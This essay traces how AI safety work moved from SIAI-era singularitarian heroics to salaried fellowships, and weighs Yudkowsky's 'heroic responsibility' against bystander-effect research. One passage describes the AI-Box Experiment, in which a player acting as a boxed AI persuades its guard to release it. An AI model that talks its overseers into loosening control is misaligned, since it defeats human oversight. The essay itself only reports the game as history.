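# From heroic world-saving to professional careers in AI safety

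## What changed, and how it can be judged

AI safety is the work of keeping advanced artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, especially irreversible harm. The central worry is that a system more capable than people could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that they could no longer stop it. AI alignment is the part of the field that tries to prevent this by technical means, making sure that AI systems "do what their creators want them to do" (TIME, 2023). MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, describes its purpose as helping to prevent human extinction from artificial superintelligence.

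In the early 2000s, few people worked on AI safety, and some of them believed the outcome might depend on them personally. By 2026, the field had courses, fellowships, hiring rounds and salaried teams devoted to the same concern. This change is easy to see, but its effect on the people who do the work is much harder to establish.

### The groups involved

The earliest of these groups called themselves singularitarians, after the "singularity", the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence through technology. The word at first loosely described people who expected such an event. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI and decision theory, narrowed it in *The Singularitarian Principles* (2000) to people who act to bring the singularity about. He roughly scored how far different levels of effort met this requirement: 25% for helping when a chance came along, 50% for looking for chances,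 and 80% for full-scale planning. According to *Singularitarianism* (steven0461, Trenor and Sotala, 2013), the term in its early usage meant an activist stance for the benefit of humanity as a whole, and in particular the movement around Yudkowsky's institute.

That institute was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), which Yudkowsky founded in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins and which has been called MIRI since 2013. MIRI says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Between 2000 and 2003, Yudkowsky came to think that aligning such an AI with humane values would be a problem, and the institute then turned most of its research to that. So the first people to make AI safety their life's work had started out trying to build the kind of AI they came to see as dangerous, and for some years they still planned to build a safe version of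 it.

The rationalist community grew up in the later 2000s around Yudkowsky's essays and the site LessWrong. Its members try to form truer beliefs and act on them more effectively, and they pay close attention to the known biases of human thinking. The term "heroic responsibility" comes from the community's fiction and refers to the view that you are responsible for the outcome, no matter which rules you followed or whom you informed.

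Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and argument to choose the causes and careers that do the most good. One of its centres was Oxford, where the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord founded the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2012, partly to house the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. EA overlaps heavily with the rationalist community, but its own way of thinking meant that someone persuaded by the case for AI risk could now treat it as a question about which job to take.

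### A short timeline

*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology on the Timelines wiki, is the source for MIRI's dates up to 2013. MIRI itself describes its later turn to the public.

- 2000: Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute on 27 July.
- 2005: The institute moves from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area. In December it opens a fundraiser in which the investor Peter Thiel matches donations up to $100,000.
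- 2009: Yudkowsky starts LessWrong in February. The institute sets up a Visiting Fellows programme, and many of the participants first heard of it through the site.
- 2012: MacAskill and Ord found the Centre for Effective Altruism.
- 2013: The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI, having just sold its annual conference, and shifts its effort from public outreach to mathematical research.
- 2021: MATS begins, a research fellowship that pairs newcomers with mentors.
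- 2023: After the success of ChatGPT, MIRI moves much of its work to telling a broad audience about extinction risk.
- 2026: Most newcomers arrive through career advice, courses, selective fellowships and salaried teams.

### A volunteer and a fellow

Two invented people may help here. They are illustrations, and neither stands for an average.

The volunteer, who is imagined, is at work in about 2005, but her surroundings are real and are described in the institute's first bulletin, *The SIAI Voice* (Emerson, 2004). The institute's stated aim was to produce the world's first artificial general intelligence (an AI with abilities as broad as a person's) and to make it friendly. Its development team had two confirmed members, including Yudkowsky. Volunteers met in an internet chat room every Sunday at 7 p.m. Eastern time. The bulletin thanked nine of them by name and listed five monthly donors,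 three of whom gave $10. The institute was also looking for major donors to match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and one person had pledged $2,000 so far.

Suppose the volunteer believes that someone will build such a machine, that almost nobody is trying to make it safe, and that the people who are trying can't yet pay one researcher a modest wage. With so few people working on the problem, she needs no great vanity to conclude that her own evenings of work might matter to the fate of the world.

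The fellow, working in 2026, found the field through a course, applied to several programmes, and got into one. A mentor with a settled research agenda reads his drafts. His stipend lasts some months, and he spends part of his time wondering who will hire him when it runs out. He assumes that if he drops out, the programme will give his place to somebody nearly as good. He may believe exactly what the volunteer does about how dangerous AI is, but he lacks her reason for thinking that he in particular has to deal with the danger.

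Real people don't divide neatly into heroes and professionals. A fellow in 2026 could still lie awake over the fate of the world, and some of the 2005 volunteers presumably came for the company. Some arrangements also fell in between, resembling both a fellowship and a group of friends who had decided to save the world. In *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, Salamon (2009) recalled a summer when 15 LessWrong readers had gathered in a big house in Santa Clara with whiteboards and projects for reducing existential risk. She invited new people to come, learn, and "consider long term life paths".

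### The parts of professionalization

Work becomes professionalized when it gains recognized entry routes, selection standards, salaries, supervisors and specialized roles. In AI safety, these features arrived at different times, and they may have different effects.

An entry route is a known series of steps by which an outsider comes to work in the field. In 2004, newcomers emailed the institute or joined the chat room. In 2009, much of the recruitment happened through LessWrong, which the institute described as "a key venue for SIAI recruitment", according to Timelines.

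A selection standard is what an organisation requires of the people it admits. SIAI had a strict one from early on. In a bulletin, Emerson referred would-be programmers to a page of requirements and asked for "the very best we can find". Standards also differ in which qualities they select for. In the discussion under the *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, a commenter who had already taken part advised that strong motivation and interest mattered most, and that applicants did not have to agree with the institute's supposed beliefs. This matters when measuring a programme's effects, because if it admits people for their motivation, its members will be motivated whether or not the programme does anything for them.

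Salary covers whether the work pays enough to live on, and who pays. A salary frees a person's time, but it also gives them an income they could lose.

Supervision means that somebody else has the standing to review the work, correct it or stop it. Mentors and employers both supervise, though usually only an employer can fire you. Supervision also includes checking the books, which even a group focused on the far future needs. Timelines records that the institute reported $118,803 in theft for 2009, that an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, uncovered it in November, and that by December she was Chief Compliance Officer.

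Specialization makes each person responsible for one part of the work. SIAI began to specialize in the spring of 2004, when it appointed an executive director and an advocacy director within five weeks of each other.

So the institute of 2004 already had job titles and a demanding selection standard, while it had hardly any salaries and, for most of its volunteers, only the lightest supervision. "Professionalization" is too coarse a word to carry a causal claim on its own. Say that safety researchers at some company rarely object to its decisions. Perhaps they fear for their salaries. Perhaps a manager filters what reaches the top, or the company hired agreeable people to begin with, or each researcher regards the decision as another department's business. All four would look the same from outside, and each calls for a different remedy. (Savings help against the fear of losing one's pay and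 do nothing about the hiring.)

### Three questions and their working meanings

To judge whether the change made people care less, move more slowly, or think less for themselves, each question has to be tied to something a person could observe. Otherwise, the questions invite nostalgia from one side and self-congratulation from the other.

Motivation here means why people start and whether they stay. Someone may start out of dread and stay for the colleagues, or start for a good salary and come to care a great deal. Whether people stay is easier to check than why they started, but it has to be judged against the alternatives they had. If a volunteer leaves after six months because she has to pay rent, that does not show that she cared less than a salaried researcher who stays for six years. Motivation is easier to judge when people carry on after the money or prestige goes away, or leave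 when both are on offer.

Urgency means how fast people act once they conclude that something matters, and what they lose by acting that fast. They may lose money, schooling, health or friendships, and their work may contain mistakes that a slower pace would have caught. Long hours are a poor measure by themselves, since people can hurry at one thing in order to hold back on another. SIAI did this in 2004, when it hurried to recruit people and develop theory but deliberately held back on building AI. Emerson called the search for developers a top priority and was in a rush to get a website up before the film *I, Robot* opened that July. The same bulletin set out a policy of not starting any project with a major potential for existential risk until someone had proven that the net result would be good for all of humanity.

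Independent judgment means forming one's own views and acting on them even against one's group or employer. Deference, the opposite of forming one's own view, means adopting a view because trusted people hold it, without working through the reasons. Agreement alone doesn't prove deference, since two people can reason their way to the same conclusion. A person is more likely to have formed their own view if they can give the reasons for it, can say what would change their mind, and have at some point disagreed with people whose good opinion they wanted. Forming a view and acting on it are separate, since a researcher can independently conclude that their employer is wrong and say nothing, or protest loudly over an opinion adopted from friends.

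Unpaid people are not necessarily more independent than paid ones. A volunteer in 2005 had no boss, but she valued the respect of a small circle that may have included nearly everyone who shared her main concern. The founding documents show this tension. Yudkowsky wrote that being a Singularitarian was a personal decision, not a communal one, and that he had no particular authority to define the principles. A few paragraphs later, he listed "to shape Singularitarians by shaping the meme" among his purposes in writing the principles down.

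### What evidence exists

The founding texts are the best evidence of what leading figures asked of their readers, but they are poor evidence of how many readers complied. Philosophical arguments and psychological experiments help in judging whether a sense of sole responsibility should make people act better, though the experiments mostly concern other people in other situations. Institutional records such as bulletins, calls for applicants and job descriptions establish dates, pay and roles, but they often have a second purpose. The 2004 bulletin, for example, was also an appeal for money, and a charity asking for donations has reason to emphasize how much each donor matters.

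Counts of workers, applicants and later jobs show the size of the change but not the reasons for it. Personal accounts give reasons, but their writers volunteer themselves and are probably more articulate, and perhaps more troubled, than colleagues who never wrote one. Interviews partly correct for this because an interviewer can put the same questions to people who would not have come forward, though they still depend on memory. The best evidence on whether people act against an employer is their observed conduct, including who resigned, who refused an order, who objected in public and what consequences they faced. It misses disagreements that people kept to themselves or settled quietly in a meeting.

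Nobody appears to have run a controlled comparison of the two ways of working. A proper one would randomly assign similar newcomers either to unpaid work under a strong sense of personal responsibility or to a paid position with a mentor, then follow both groups for years. It seems unlikely that anyone would fund this or that many newcomers would agree to it.

The remaining evidence is mostly comparison across time, and too much else changed over those twenty years to isolate a cause. Funding grew, the technology went from speculation to a product in daily use, and the kind of person who hears about AI risk changed. If a fellow in 2026 feels less personally responsible than a volunteer did in 2005, the cause may be his stipend, his mentor, or the fact that many more people now work on the problem. In the last case, he may be right to feel less responsible. Comparisons within a single period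 are more informative where they are available, such as comparing independent researchers with employees in the same year, or one person before and after taking a job at an AI company.

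## What the early writings asked of their readers

Yudkowsky first made demands of himself, taking on problems that most people with an idea for a program don't consider their own. In June 1999, when he was nineteen, someone on a futurist mailing list asked whether he had started building the AI he had described online. In his answer, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept* (1999), he wrote that he had been thinking about it a lot, since it was his "lifegoal", but that designing it wasn't enough. He also had to make sure that the internet could run the program and that programmers could code it, and he was worried about the health of the hardware industry.

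The program was to be a "seed AI", a term Yudkowsky coined. LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines it as an AI that starts with minimal intelligence and keeps rewriting its own source code without human help, reaching the human level or beyond. In *The Plan to Singularity* (2000), Yudkowsky sketched a complete path to that point. He wrote that nobody had a competing plan and that he intended to spend his life carrying this one out. Readers who shared the goal could join a mailing list.

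### The duties of a Singularitarian

In his principles for Singularitarians, which he revised in April 2001, Yudkowsky turned this private resolve into something other people could adopt. He asked mostly for a state of mind. He admitted that many of his readers weren't as active as they would like to be, and that for now their activism might just be waiting for something to do. But they needed the will to act, and it had to be their own. If every other Singularitarian died in a "tragic trucking accident", he wrote, the last one left would carry on alone.

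Yudkowsky used three imaginary people to explain what this principle meant for money and jobs. Alice gives Bob a million dollars to carry out a plan, and Bob hires Carol to write an AI. In Yudkowsky's view, Bob owes Alice no gratitude and Carol owes Bob no obedience, because each is pursuing a personal goal and using the others to reach it. Carol is using Bob to get more time for writing AIs, so she isn't really an employee. This is very different from ordinary employment, even though Carol is paid. Yudkowsky warned that the principle might reflect his own philosophy more than the other principles did, and called it "a potential rather than an actuality".

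The same 2001 document had some checks on vanity and ruthlessness. Singularitarians had to count anyone else's success as their own, and Yudkowsky saw no place in the community for someone who would regard a singularity brought about by others as a failure. He also ruled out some means, even for saving the world. He expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to lead to a short global war, and he wanted AI to arrive first, yet he opposed banning or regulating nanotechnology. His reasons were partly tactical, since a ban might spread to AI or leave the work to terrorists. He also objected on ethical grounds, because he thought beings with human emotions can't trust themselves to steer the future without safeguards.

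Yudkowsky's early writings were already urgent, but he still thought that humanity's best chance of survival was to create the singularity as fast as possible, a view that would alarm most AI safety researchers today. About 150,000 people died every day, and he believed that delay meant more people would die of old age. His four grandparents were alive, and he wanted them to stay that way. A reader persuaded by this in 2001 would have hurried to bring the singularity about. Yudkowsky later changed his mind about what was dangerous but still felt responsible, which is a reason not to treat the strength of such a feeling as evidence that the plan it motivates is sound.

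He also promised readers a clear conscience in return. He wrote that because he was working to end all the suffering in the world, he could look anyone squarely in the eye and lived free of the background guilt of a comfortable Western life. "All you have to do is try to help save the world," he told them. In 2001 he treated trying as enough, an idea he later attacked in several essays.

### A page meant to scare people away

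The institute's recruitment page for programmers, "So You Want To Be A Seed AI Programmer", asked for exceptional ability as well as will. Jeff Kaufman, a programmer and effective altruist, quoted parts of it in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) and dated it to 2003. According to the page, some of the programming could be separated from the deep problems of AI, so there might be a limited number of places for "nongeniuses", but applicants should expect very tight competition for them. Yudkowsky also mocked credentials, writing that he was tempted to call a doctorate in AI "negatively useful" but joking that he wouldn't permanently disqualify anyone who had earned one in their reckless youth.

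He wrote that much of the page was there to scare people off. He said he believed every word, but that the people he would end up hiring didn't need to read it because a hint would have been enough for them.

This is a strange way to hire, because a test that the right person passes by finding everything obvious selects for people who already think like the examiner. It also relies on self-assessment, so it turns away gifted programmers who doubt themselves without deterring cranks who believe they have solved intelligence. Some capable people later said the page had discouraged them from approaching the institute at all. Yudkowsky replied that he had written it for people who wanted a place on the final programming team, not for everyone who might want to work there.

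Kaufman came across the page while asking machine learning researchers what they thought of AI risk. One of them cited it as obviously the work of a crank, and Kaufman himself had first guessed it was a parody of Yudkowsky. He wrote to ask Yudkowsky whether the page had seemed reasonable to him at the time. He also asked whether Yudkowsky now saw it like an old scientific paper that the field has moved past, or wanted to retract it. Yudkowsky skimmed the page and answered that it was more like the old paper.

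By the end of the decade, the institute was recruiting in a very different tone. Its *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* reasoned that looking at an extra application takes little effort, while losing a capable applicant is a serious loss, which was the opposite of the scare page's logic. Applicants earned bonus points for brilliance at mathematics, management experience or extraversion. The *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* likewise asked for any one of a list of traits, such as knowing how to get a paper through a journal. In its call for that summer's fellows, the Singularity Institute (2010) still described its work as "the world's most important task", but it asked for less commitment than before. People could come for as little as a week, and the institute offered to pay for flights, room and board.

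### Winning instead of trying

In the autumn of 2008, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky wrote a series of blog essays about effort. The bleakest of them, "Beyond the Reach of God", provides the premise that the laws of physics don't rule out an outcome because it would be too terrible. Humanity can go extinct, and no parent, god or sense of fairness will prevent this because people meant well. If that is right, the only thing that matters is whether what people do works.

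In "Trying to Try", Yudkowsky distinguished setting out to win from setting out to make an effort, since you can make an effort and still lose. He extended this distinction into a scale of increasing effort in *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* (2008), using a game he called the AI-Box Experiment as his example. One player pretends to be an AI sealed inside a computer and tries to persuade the other, who guards it, to let it out, using only words. The guard wins by continuing to refuse. Yudkowsky had played the AI twice, with $10 at stake in the first game and $20 in the second, and had talked his way out both times. He has never said how, except that there was no clever trick and he "just did it the hard way".

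Yudkowsky asked readers facing a seemingly impossible problem to make solving it their goal, rather than making a certain kind of effort. His example was playing an AI that has to get out of a box when you can't imagine how anyone could do it. Resolving to get better with each attempt may not be enough, because improvement could take years and some problems don't allow even one failure. A desperate effort, as if your life were at stake, doesn't help if you only push harder on the approaches you know, since a problem looks impossible when none of them leads to a solution. Yudkowsky called leaving your training and comfort zone behind an extraordinary effort, but he thought this goal could also be met without solving the problem. He imagined someone who brainstorms for five minutes and comes up with wacky ideas, none of which would work. That person has left his comfort zone but hasn't got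 out of the box.

He objected that people making an ordinary effort are trying to satisfy an audience. When AI researchers told him that safe AI was impossible, he suspected that most hadn't given it even five minutes. If they did agree to five minutes by the clock, he thought, they would do it only so they could say they had tried, "to make themselves defensible". A person can do everything colleagues would expect, and be beyond reproach, without making any progress on the problem. For most work this hardly matters, since somebody else can try again next year, but it matters a lot if nobody would survive the failure.

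Yudkowsky asked readers to keep in view every reason the task couldn't be done while fully intending to do it. He said he wasn't recommending confidence, since convincing yourself that you will win is a way of escaping that strain, as is grabbing the first solution that comes to mind. When people asked how likely he was to succeed in building a safe AI, he said he didn't know how to put a number on it.

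He was also frank about the toll these efforts took on him. After the first two games, people offered him stakes in the thousands of dollars, and he played three more. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like who he became when he started to lose. One desperate effort that ended in defeat wrecked him for that day and the next. He warned readers that they could fail too, writing "But you can lose. It's allowed to happen." He advised them to keep this level of effort for very special occasions, and to take an easy shortcut if they found one.

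The games are weak evidence that the attitude works. He played five, all that is public about what happened in them is that he won three, and he admitted that the task had never seemed impossible to him. His argument about defensible effort doesn't depend on the games, because it describes something familiar, such as a meeting held only so that people can say they met.

### What Harry told Hermione

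Yudkowsky's most widely read statement of the ethic is in *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a story he published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. It retells the Harry Potter books with a Harry who grew up in a scientist's house and tries to reason his way through the school of magic. Yudkowsky told Scientific American, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, that he used fiction because it conveys experience, while nonfiction conveys knowledge.

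In chapter 75, bullies have beaten up a pupil named Hannah, and other girls are at risk. Harry accuses his friend Hermione of thinking that her job is done once she has told Professor McGonagall, a senior teacher. The term "heroic responsibility" comes from his speech to her, which LessWrong quotes in its entry on the term. He says it means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault", and that it is no excuse that you followed the school rules, that somebody else is in charge, or that you tried your best.

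Hermione can still tell McGonagall, and that may well be her best move, since a teacher has powers that no pupil has. But Harry denies that telling her hands over the responsibility. If McGonagall does nothing, or if she acts and fails, the girls still get hurt, and in Harry's view Hermione has failed them. Her job ends only when they are "permanently" safe.

Part of this is good practice. A nurse who reports a wrong dose to a doctor and sees that nobody corrects it should report it again, more forcefully, and then go to someone else. Many workplaces would run better if more people did this. But Harry goes much further and holds Hermione responsible, without exception, for things she couldn't have prevented.

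Harry's rule is harsher than what Yudkowsky had asked for in 2008. In that earlier essay, he advised readers to aim at the result, because any lesser target would let them stop too soon. If they really aimed at it and still lost, the loss was painful but nothing worse. Harry's speech is about blame, and a person could accept the advice about aiming while entirely rejecting his rule. Harry is a schoolboy in a novel, and Yudkowsky may not agree with him, but the LessWrong entry uses Harry's rule as the definition and quotes only his side of the argument.

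Two later nonfiction pieces took up the idea. In "On saving the world" (2014), Nate Soares, who went on to run MIRI, described how he resolved in his teens to save the world. He originally meant to do it by fixing the way societies coordinate, and turned to AI only years later, after he came across LessWrong. For people like him, AI risk gave direction to a sense of duty they already had.

Yudkowsky's "Hero Licensing" (2017) is a dialogue in which a sceptic tells him that he lacks the standing to expect his Harry Potter story to succeed on the scale he hopes for. Yudkowsky answers that no licence for such hopes exists. He argues that whether a project can succeed depends on the project and the person's skill, and that asking whether someone of his rank is allowed to attempt it is a question about status disguised as one about probability. This is the earlier principle of independence, applied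 to credentials instead of authority. However, outsiders can't inspect a stranger's skill directly, and a track record is often the best evidence they have, so a person who needs no licence to begin may still need to give others some reason to help.

### Superhero mathematicians

The Singularity Institute meanwhile wanted to recruit people who answered this call into a small team and build the safe AI itself. In February 2011, when the institute was more than ten years old, it had still not formed that team. According to notes from that month on the website of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011), Yudkowsky was writing two books on rationality and planning to attend a conference, where he hoped to make the connections he would need to form a team "down the line".

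Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, set out the plan in *Building toward a Friendly AI team* (2012). "Friendly AI" was the institute's name for a powerful AI whose aims are good for people. Members would need mathematical ability at about the level of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. They would have to be trustworthy, because most of the work would concern AI designs that could be dangerous in careless hands, and robustly altruistic, because the fate of humanity might depend on them. They also had to be unusually rational, and hard-working enough to have the attitude of "shut up and do the impossible", the title of an earlier essay. And they had to be so committed to reducing AI risk that neither a hedge fund nor Google could lure them away, along with what they knew. Muehlhauser called such people "superhero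 mathematicians" and thought the number of them on Earth "may be very close to 0".

Since the institute couldn't find these people, it planned to develop them. It would start with people who had mathematical talent, which seemed the hardest quality to teach, and train them in rationality and AI risk. It would watch for the few who became deeply committed, pick the most altriustic and determined among them, and try them out for three months before choosing the best. Apart from the word "superhero", this is recognizably a talent pipeline, with outreach, training, selection and a probationary period. In the same post, Muehlhauser reported on the donor database and the search for a professional bookkeeper, and insisted that such boring things were incredibly important. Professionalization began within the institute, among the same people who wanted heroes.

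Muehlhauser was less sure of the goal than the job description suggests. He wrote that it wasn't obvious the institute should host such a team. He defended the preparations by arguing that a better organization and more committed people would be useful either way.

Some commenters criticized the selection criteria. One argued that a highly rational person would be fairly uncertain about morality, and would think AI risk was probably the best thing to work on while staying ready to change their mind. If so, the institute might do better to choose the more rational candidate over the more altruistic one. The same commenter asked who would catch the mistakes of the team's one philosophical thinker if everyone else was there to do mathematics. These objections point to a problem with the plan, since selecting people who will never leave also excludes some who would leave for good reasons.

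### Karnofsky's criticism

That same year Holden Karnofsky, a sympathetic outsider, judged the Singularity Institute by its own standard. He was co-executive director of GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the best ones to donors, and people kept asking him to evaluate the institute. The year before, he had asked the investor Jaan Tallinn, one of the institute's supporters, what it had produced that would help make AI safe. In the transcript that GiveWell (2011) published, Tallinn answered that he knew little of its research, and that its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem in the first place.

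In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute. He also argued that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating, and that the risk of an AI catastrophe would rise if people accepted its arguments.

Karnofsky's main objection was to the plan of building a safe AI from theory. He asked readers to suppose that the institute had created a superhuman AI and had a formal argument that its goals were safe. The institute believed the argument was airtight, and 100 of the most intelligent and relevantly experienced people in the world had checked it. Even then, he put the chance of disaster above 90% if the AI were switched on, though he acknowledged that he had no tight argument for that figure. The proof might contain an error or prove the wrong thing, or the AI might have a faulty picture of the world that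 became apparent only once it had started changing things. He quoted a LessWrong comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong, after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail without feedback along the way, and this one allowed no experiment before the AI was switched on.

Karnofsky also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent works out the best action and carries it out. Karnofsky saw no reason why a very intelligent AI couldn't run as a tool, and he couldn't find any public writing in which the institute explained why not.

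Karnofsky's criticism is strong when set against the 2008 essays, in which Yudkowsky taught his readers that only the result counts and that sincere effort earns nothing. Karnofsky accepted that the people involved were sincere, but argued that a brilliant team determined to win, with no way to test its theory, could cause the outcome its members had devoted their lives to preventing. People can take the outcome they want seriously, as the ethic requires, without knowing whether their plan will achieve it, and someone who has accepted total responsibility may find it harder than most to hear that the plan is bad.

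The institute took Karnofsky's criticism rather well. Muehlhauser read a draft and told him that his complaints were generally either correct, especially those about the organization's past competence, or incorrect but never clearly answered by the institute in writing. He said he was working on both problems. By September, Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky had each published a response, and Karnofsky had replied to them in the comments. Karnofsky had hoped for this kind of reception. He wrote that most of the institute's supporters cared more about its mission than about the institute, and that he wished this attitude were more common among charities.

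Karnofsky exercised independent judgment as part of his job as a professional evaluator, not as a volunteer who had sworn to save the world. For a long time he gave his doubts little weight because he assumed that people closer to the subject understood something he had missed. After talking at length with supporters and well-informed non-supporters, he concluded that his objections did not come from a layman's confusion. He published them on LessWrong, where the people most likely to disagree would read them, and explained what might change his mind.

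### How many readers complied

These documents show only what a few writers preached. Many people enjoyed chapter 75, and most of them presumably carried on with work or school as they would have anyway. Others may have rearranged their lives around it without writing about it. Soares did write about it, but he went on to run the institute, which makes him a very unusual reader.

Muehlhauser's estimate is some evidence about the most demanding version of what the early writings asked. When he wrote that almost nobody on Earth might qualify for the team, he singled out the requirement of commitment to reducing AI risk, not a shortage of mathematical talent. He wrote this twelve years after the institute's founding and nearly four years after Yudkowsky had told his readers to shut up and do the impossible.

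## Arguments for and against taking sole responsibility

That few people lived by the ethic doesn't make it mistaken. Harry asserts it more than he argues for it, but readers have since supplied an argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. Institutions leave some important tasks to nobody, or to somebody who won't do them.
2. When several people could take up such a task, each waits for the others.
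3. So the task gets done only if somebody decides to own the outcome, whatever their job title.
4. You can't make that decision for anyone else, so you should make it yourself.

Rationalists have recently explained the idea to newcomers with the example of a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. The customer rings sales, which passes him to legal, which passes him to the garage. The garage can't find a replacement and sends him back to legal, which sends him to finance, which sends him to the garage again. The owner has an obvious reason to step in, since she will lose the money. But suppose an intern in the legal department notices the problem. She could reasonably decide that it isn't her job, or she could tell the department heads that somebody has to decide who will deal with it. If they won't take that from an intern, she could let them think it was their own idea, or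 warn them that she will go to the owner.

In the 1890s, E. D. Morel also took responsibility for a problem outside his job, with far more at stake. He was a clerk at a British shipping company, and he noticed that its ships took guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that the rubber was being taken from its owners at gunpoint, and he set out to expose and stop the abuses.

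These examples show that such gaps exist and that a junior person can sometimes close them. They don't show how often such attempts go well, because people rarely tell stories about junior staff whose suspicions turned out to be wrong. The last step of the argument is also shaky, because even if somebody has to own a problem, it doesn't follow that everybody should, or that whoever notices it first is the right person. The claim that people wait for one another is easier to check, because psychologists have tested it.

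### The seizure and the smoke

In 1964 a man stabbed Kitty Genovese to death in New York while, according to the New York Times, 38 people watched from their apartments and did nothing. Commentators blamed apathy and the coldness of city life. Darley and Latané proposed in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968) that the number of witnesses was part of the explanation.

Experimenters put students at New York University alone in small rooms to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. Only one microphone worked at a time, so a student could hear the others but couldn't find out what they were doing. The other voices were recordings. One speaker mentioned that he was prone to seizures, and on his second turn he began to stammer, begged for help, choked and went quiet. The experimenters varied how many other people each student believed were listening, and timed how long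 she took to leave her room and report the seizure.

| Other bystanders she believed were listening | Reported before the victim's microphone cut out | Average time to report | Chance that at least one bystander in such a group reports by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 52 seconds | 85% |
| One | 62% | 93 seconds | 86% |
| Four | 31% | 166 seconds | 84% |

The first three columns support the claim about waiting. The last column applies a formula that Darley and Latané give in a footnote to the percentages. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With five bystanders at 31% each, that is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. Each person is much less likely to act in a group of five, but the chance that someone helps is almost the same as with a single bystander.

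The victim does lose time when bystanders believe others are listening. After 45 seconds, a lone bystander had about an even chance of having reported the seizure, while nobody who believed that four others were listening had acted. After the first minute, at least one person was likely to help, whatever the size of the group.

The students who stayed in their rooms weren't indifferent. Many had trembling hands and asked the experimenter whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané's impression was that they had never decided against helping and were still trying to make up their minds. Scales measuring traits such as alienation and social responsibility didn't predict who would help. This is some support for heroic responsibility, because a person who has settled in advance that a problem is hers has one less thing to dither about. (It is also a small experiment on students, and 20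 of the 65 who filled in a checklist afterwards said it had crossed their minds that the seizure was a fake.)

Yudkowsky's essay *Bystander Apathy* relies on a different experiment by the same two psychologists, in which the group as a whole did worse than a person alone. They let smoke seep under the door of a room. People who were alone in the room left to report it 75% of the time. When three people were in the room and none of them knew what was going on, anyone reported it only 38% of the time. If each of the three had acted as readily as the people who were alone, the smoke would have gone unreported less than 2% of the time. When the other two were actors who ignored the smoke, the real subject reported it just 10% of the time.

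These subjects could see one another, unlike the students on the intercom. In an unclear situation, people look around for cues while trying to appear calm, so everyone sees others who look calm. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Yudkowsky doubted that fear of blame could explain the whole effect, since the smoke might have harmed the subjects themselves.

### What happened outside the laboratory

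*The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) later confirmed, from a large number of studies, that people are often less likely to help when others are present. But according to *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario*, a meta-analysis found the effect weaker when the situation was dangerous, when a perpetrator was present and when the risk to the helper was physical. *Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* reports that in violent or dangerous emergencies the effect does not hold and can even reverse, with people more likely to step in when others are present.

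In an experiment by Fischer's group, participants saw a man start to get violent with a woman. When he was small and skinny, 50% of those sitting alone went to help her, compared with 6% of those sitting with someone else, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. When he was large and brutish, the figures were 44% and 40%.

In *Would I be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues studied conflicts recorded by security cameras in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander helped in nine out of ten conflicts, and typically three or four did, according to Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019). The footage included fights that the police never heard about, which matters because police files tend to leave out fights that bystanders stopped. Philpot and colleagues also point out that knowing each person is more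 reluctant to help when others are present doesn't tell you whether the victim will get help. A review of such footage, *A golden age of behavioural social psychology?*, reports that bystanders calm a conflict more successfully when there are more of them and they coordinate.

People lose time hesitating when others are present, but groups don't always stand by. They seem to fail worst when the danger is ambiguous and everyone else looks relaxed. In 2005, the risk from a machine that nobody knew how to build was much more like smoke under a door than a street fight, because the danger was unclear and most computer scientists were calm about it.

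Even there, the experiments support something milder than Harry's rule. Yudkowsky passes on the psychologist Robert Cialdini's advice to point at one person in a crowd and ask them for help. A commenter on the essay quoted Cialdini's story of his own car accident. Drivers went past until he pointed at one and told him to call the police, then pointed at two more and told them to pull over. They responded instantly once he had assigned them jobs. Following the ethic means assigning the job to yourself when nobody is pointing, but a rota or a job description assigns it in advance without relying on heroes.

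### A nurse and her ward

In 2014 a nurse in the rationalist community wrote about what Harry's rule would mean in a hospital. One of her patients weighed 600 pounds and had heart failure, and fluid was backing up into his lungs. The drugs that should have drained it weren't working, and bigger doses might have made his kidneys fail. The doctor was putting off a ventilator because, with this patient's history, it could mean six months in hospital. The nurse was with him for twelve hours a day and the doctor for five minutes. She badly wanted to find an option nobody had thought of, but she couldn't. He suffered for five days and was put on the ventilator anyway.

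Resolve didn't help her, because she had no better plan to pursue. She also quoted a doctor's description of how hospitals work. A trainee sees a strange test result and asks a specialist, who orders a scan he couldn't perform himself. A technician runs it with little idea why, a pharmacist who has never met the patient works out a dose, and a nurse gives the drug. The patient gets better, even though nobody involved understands the whole process.

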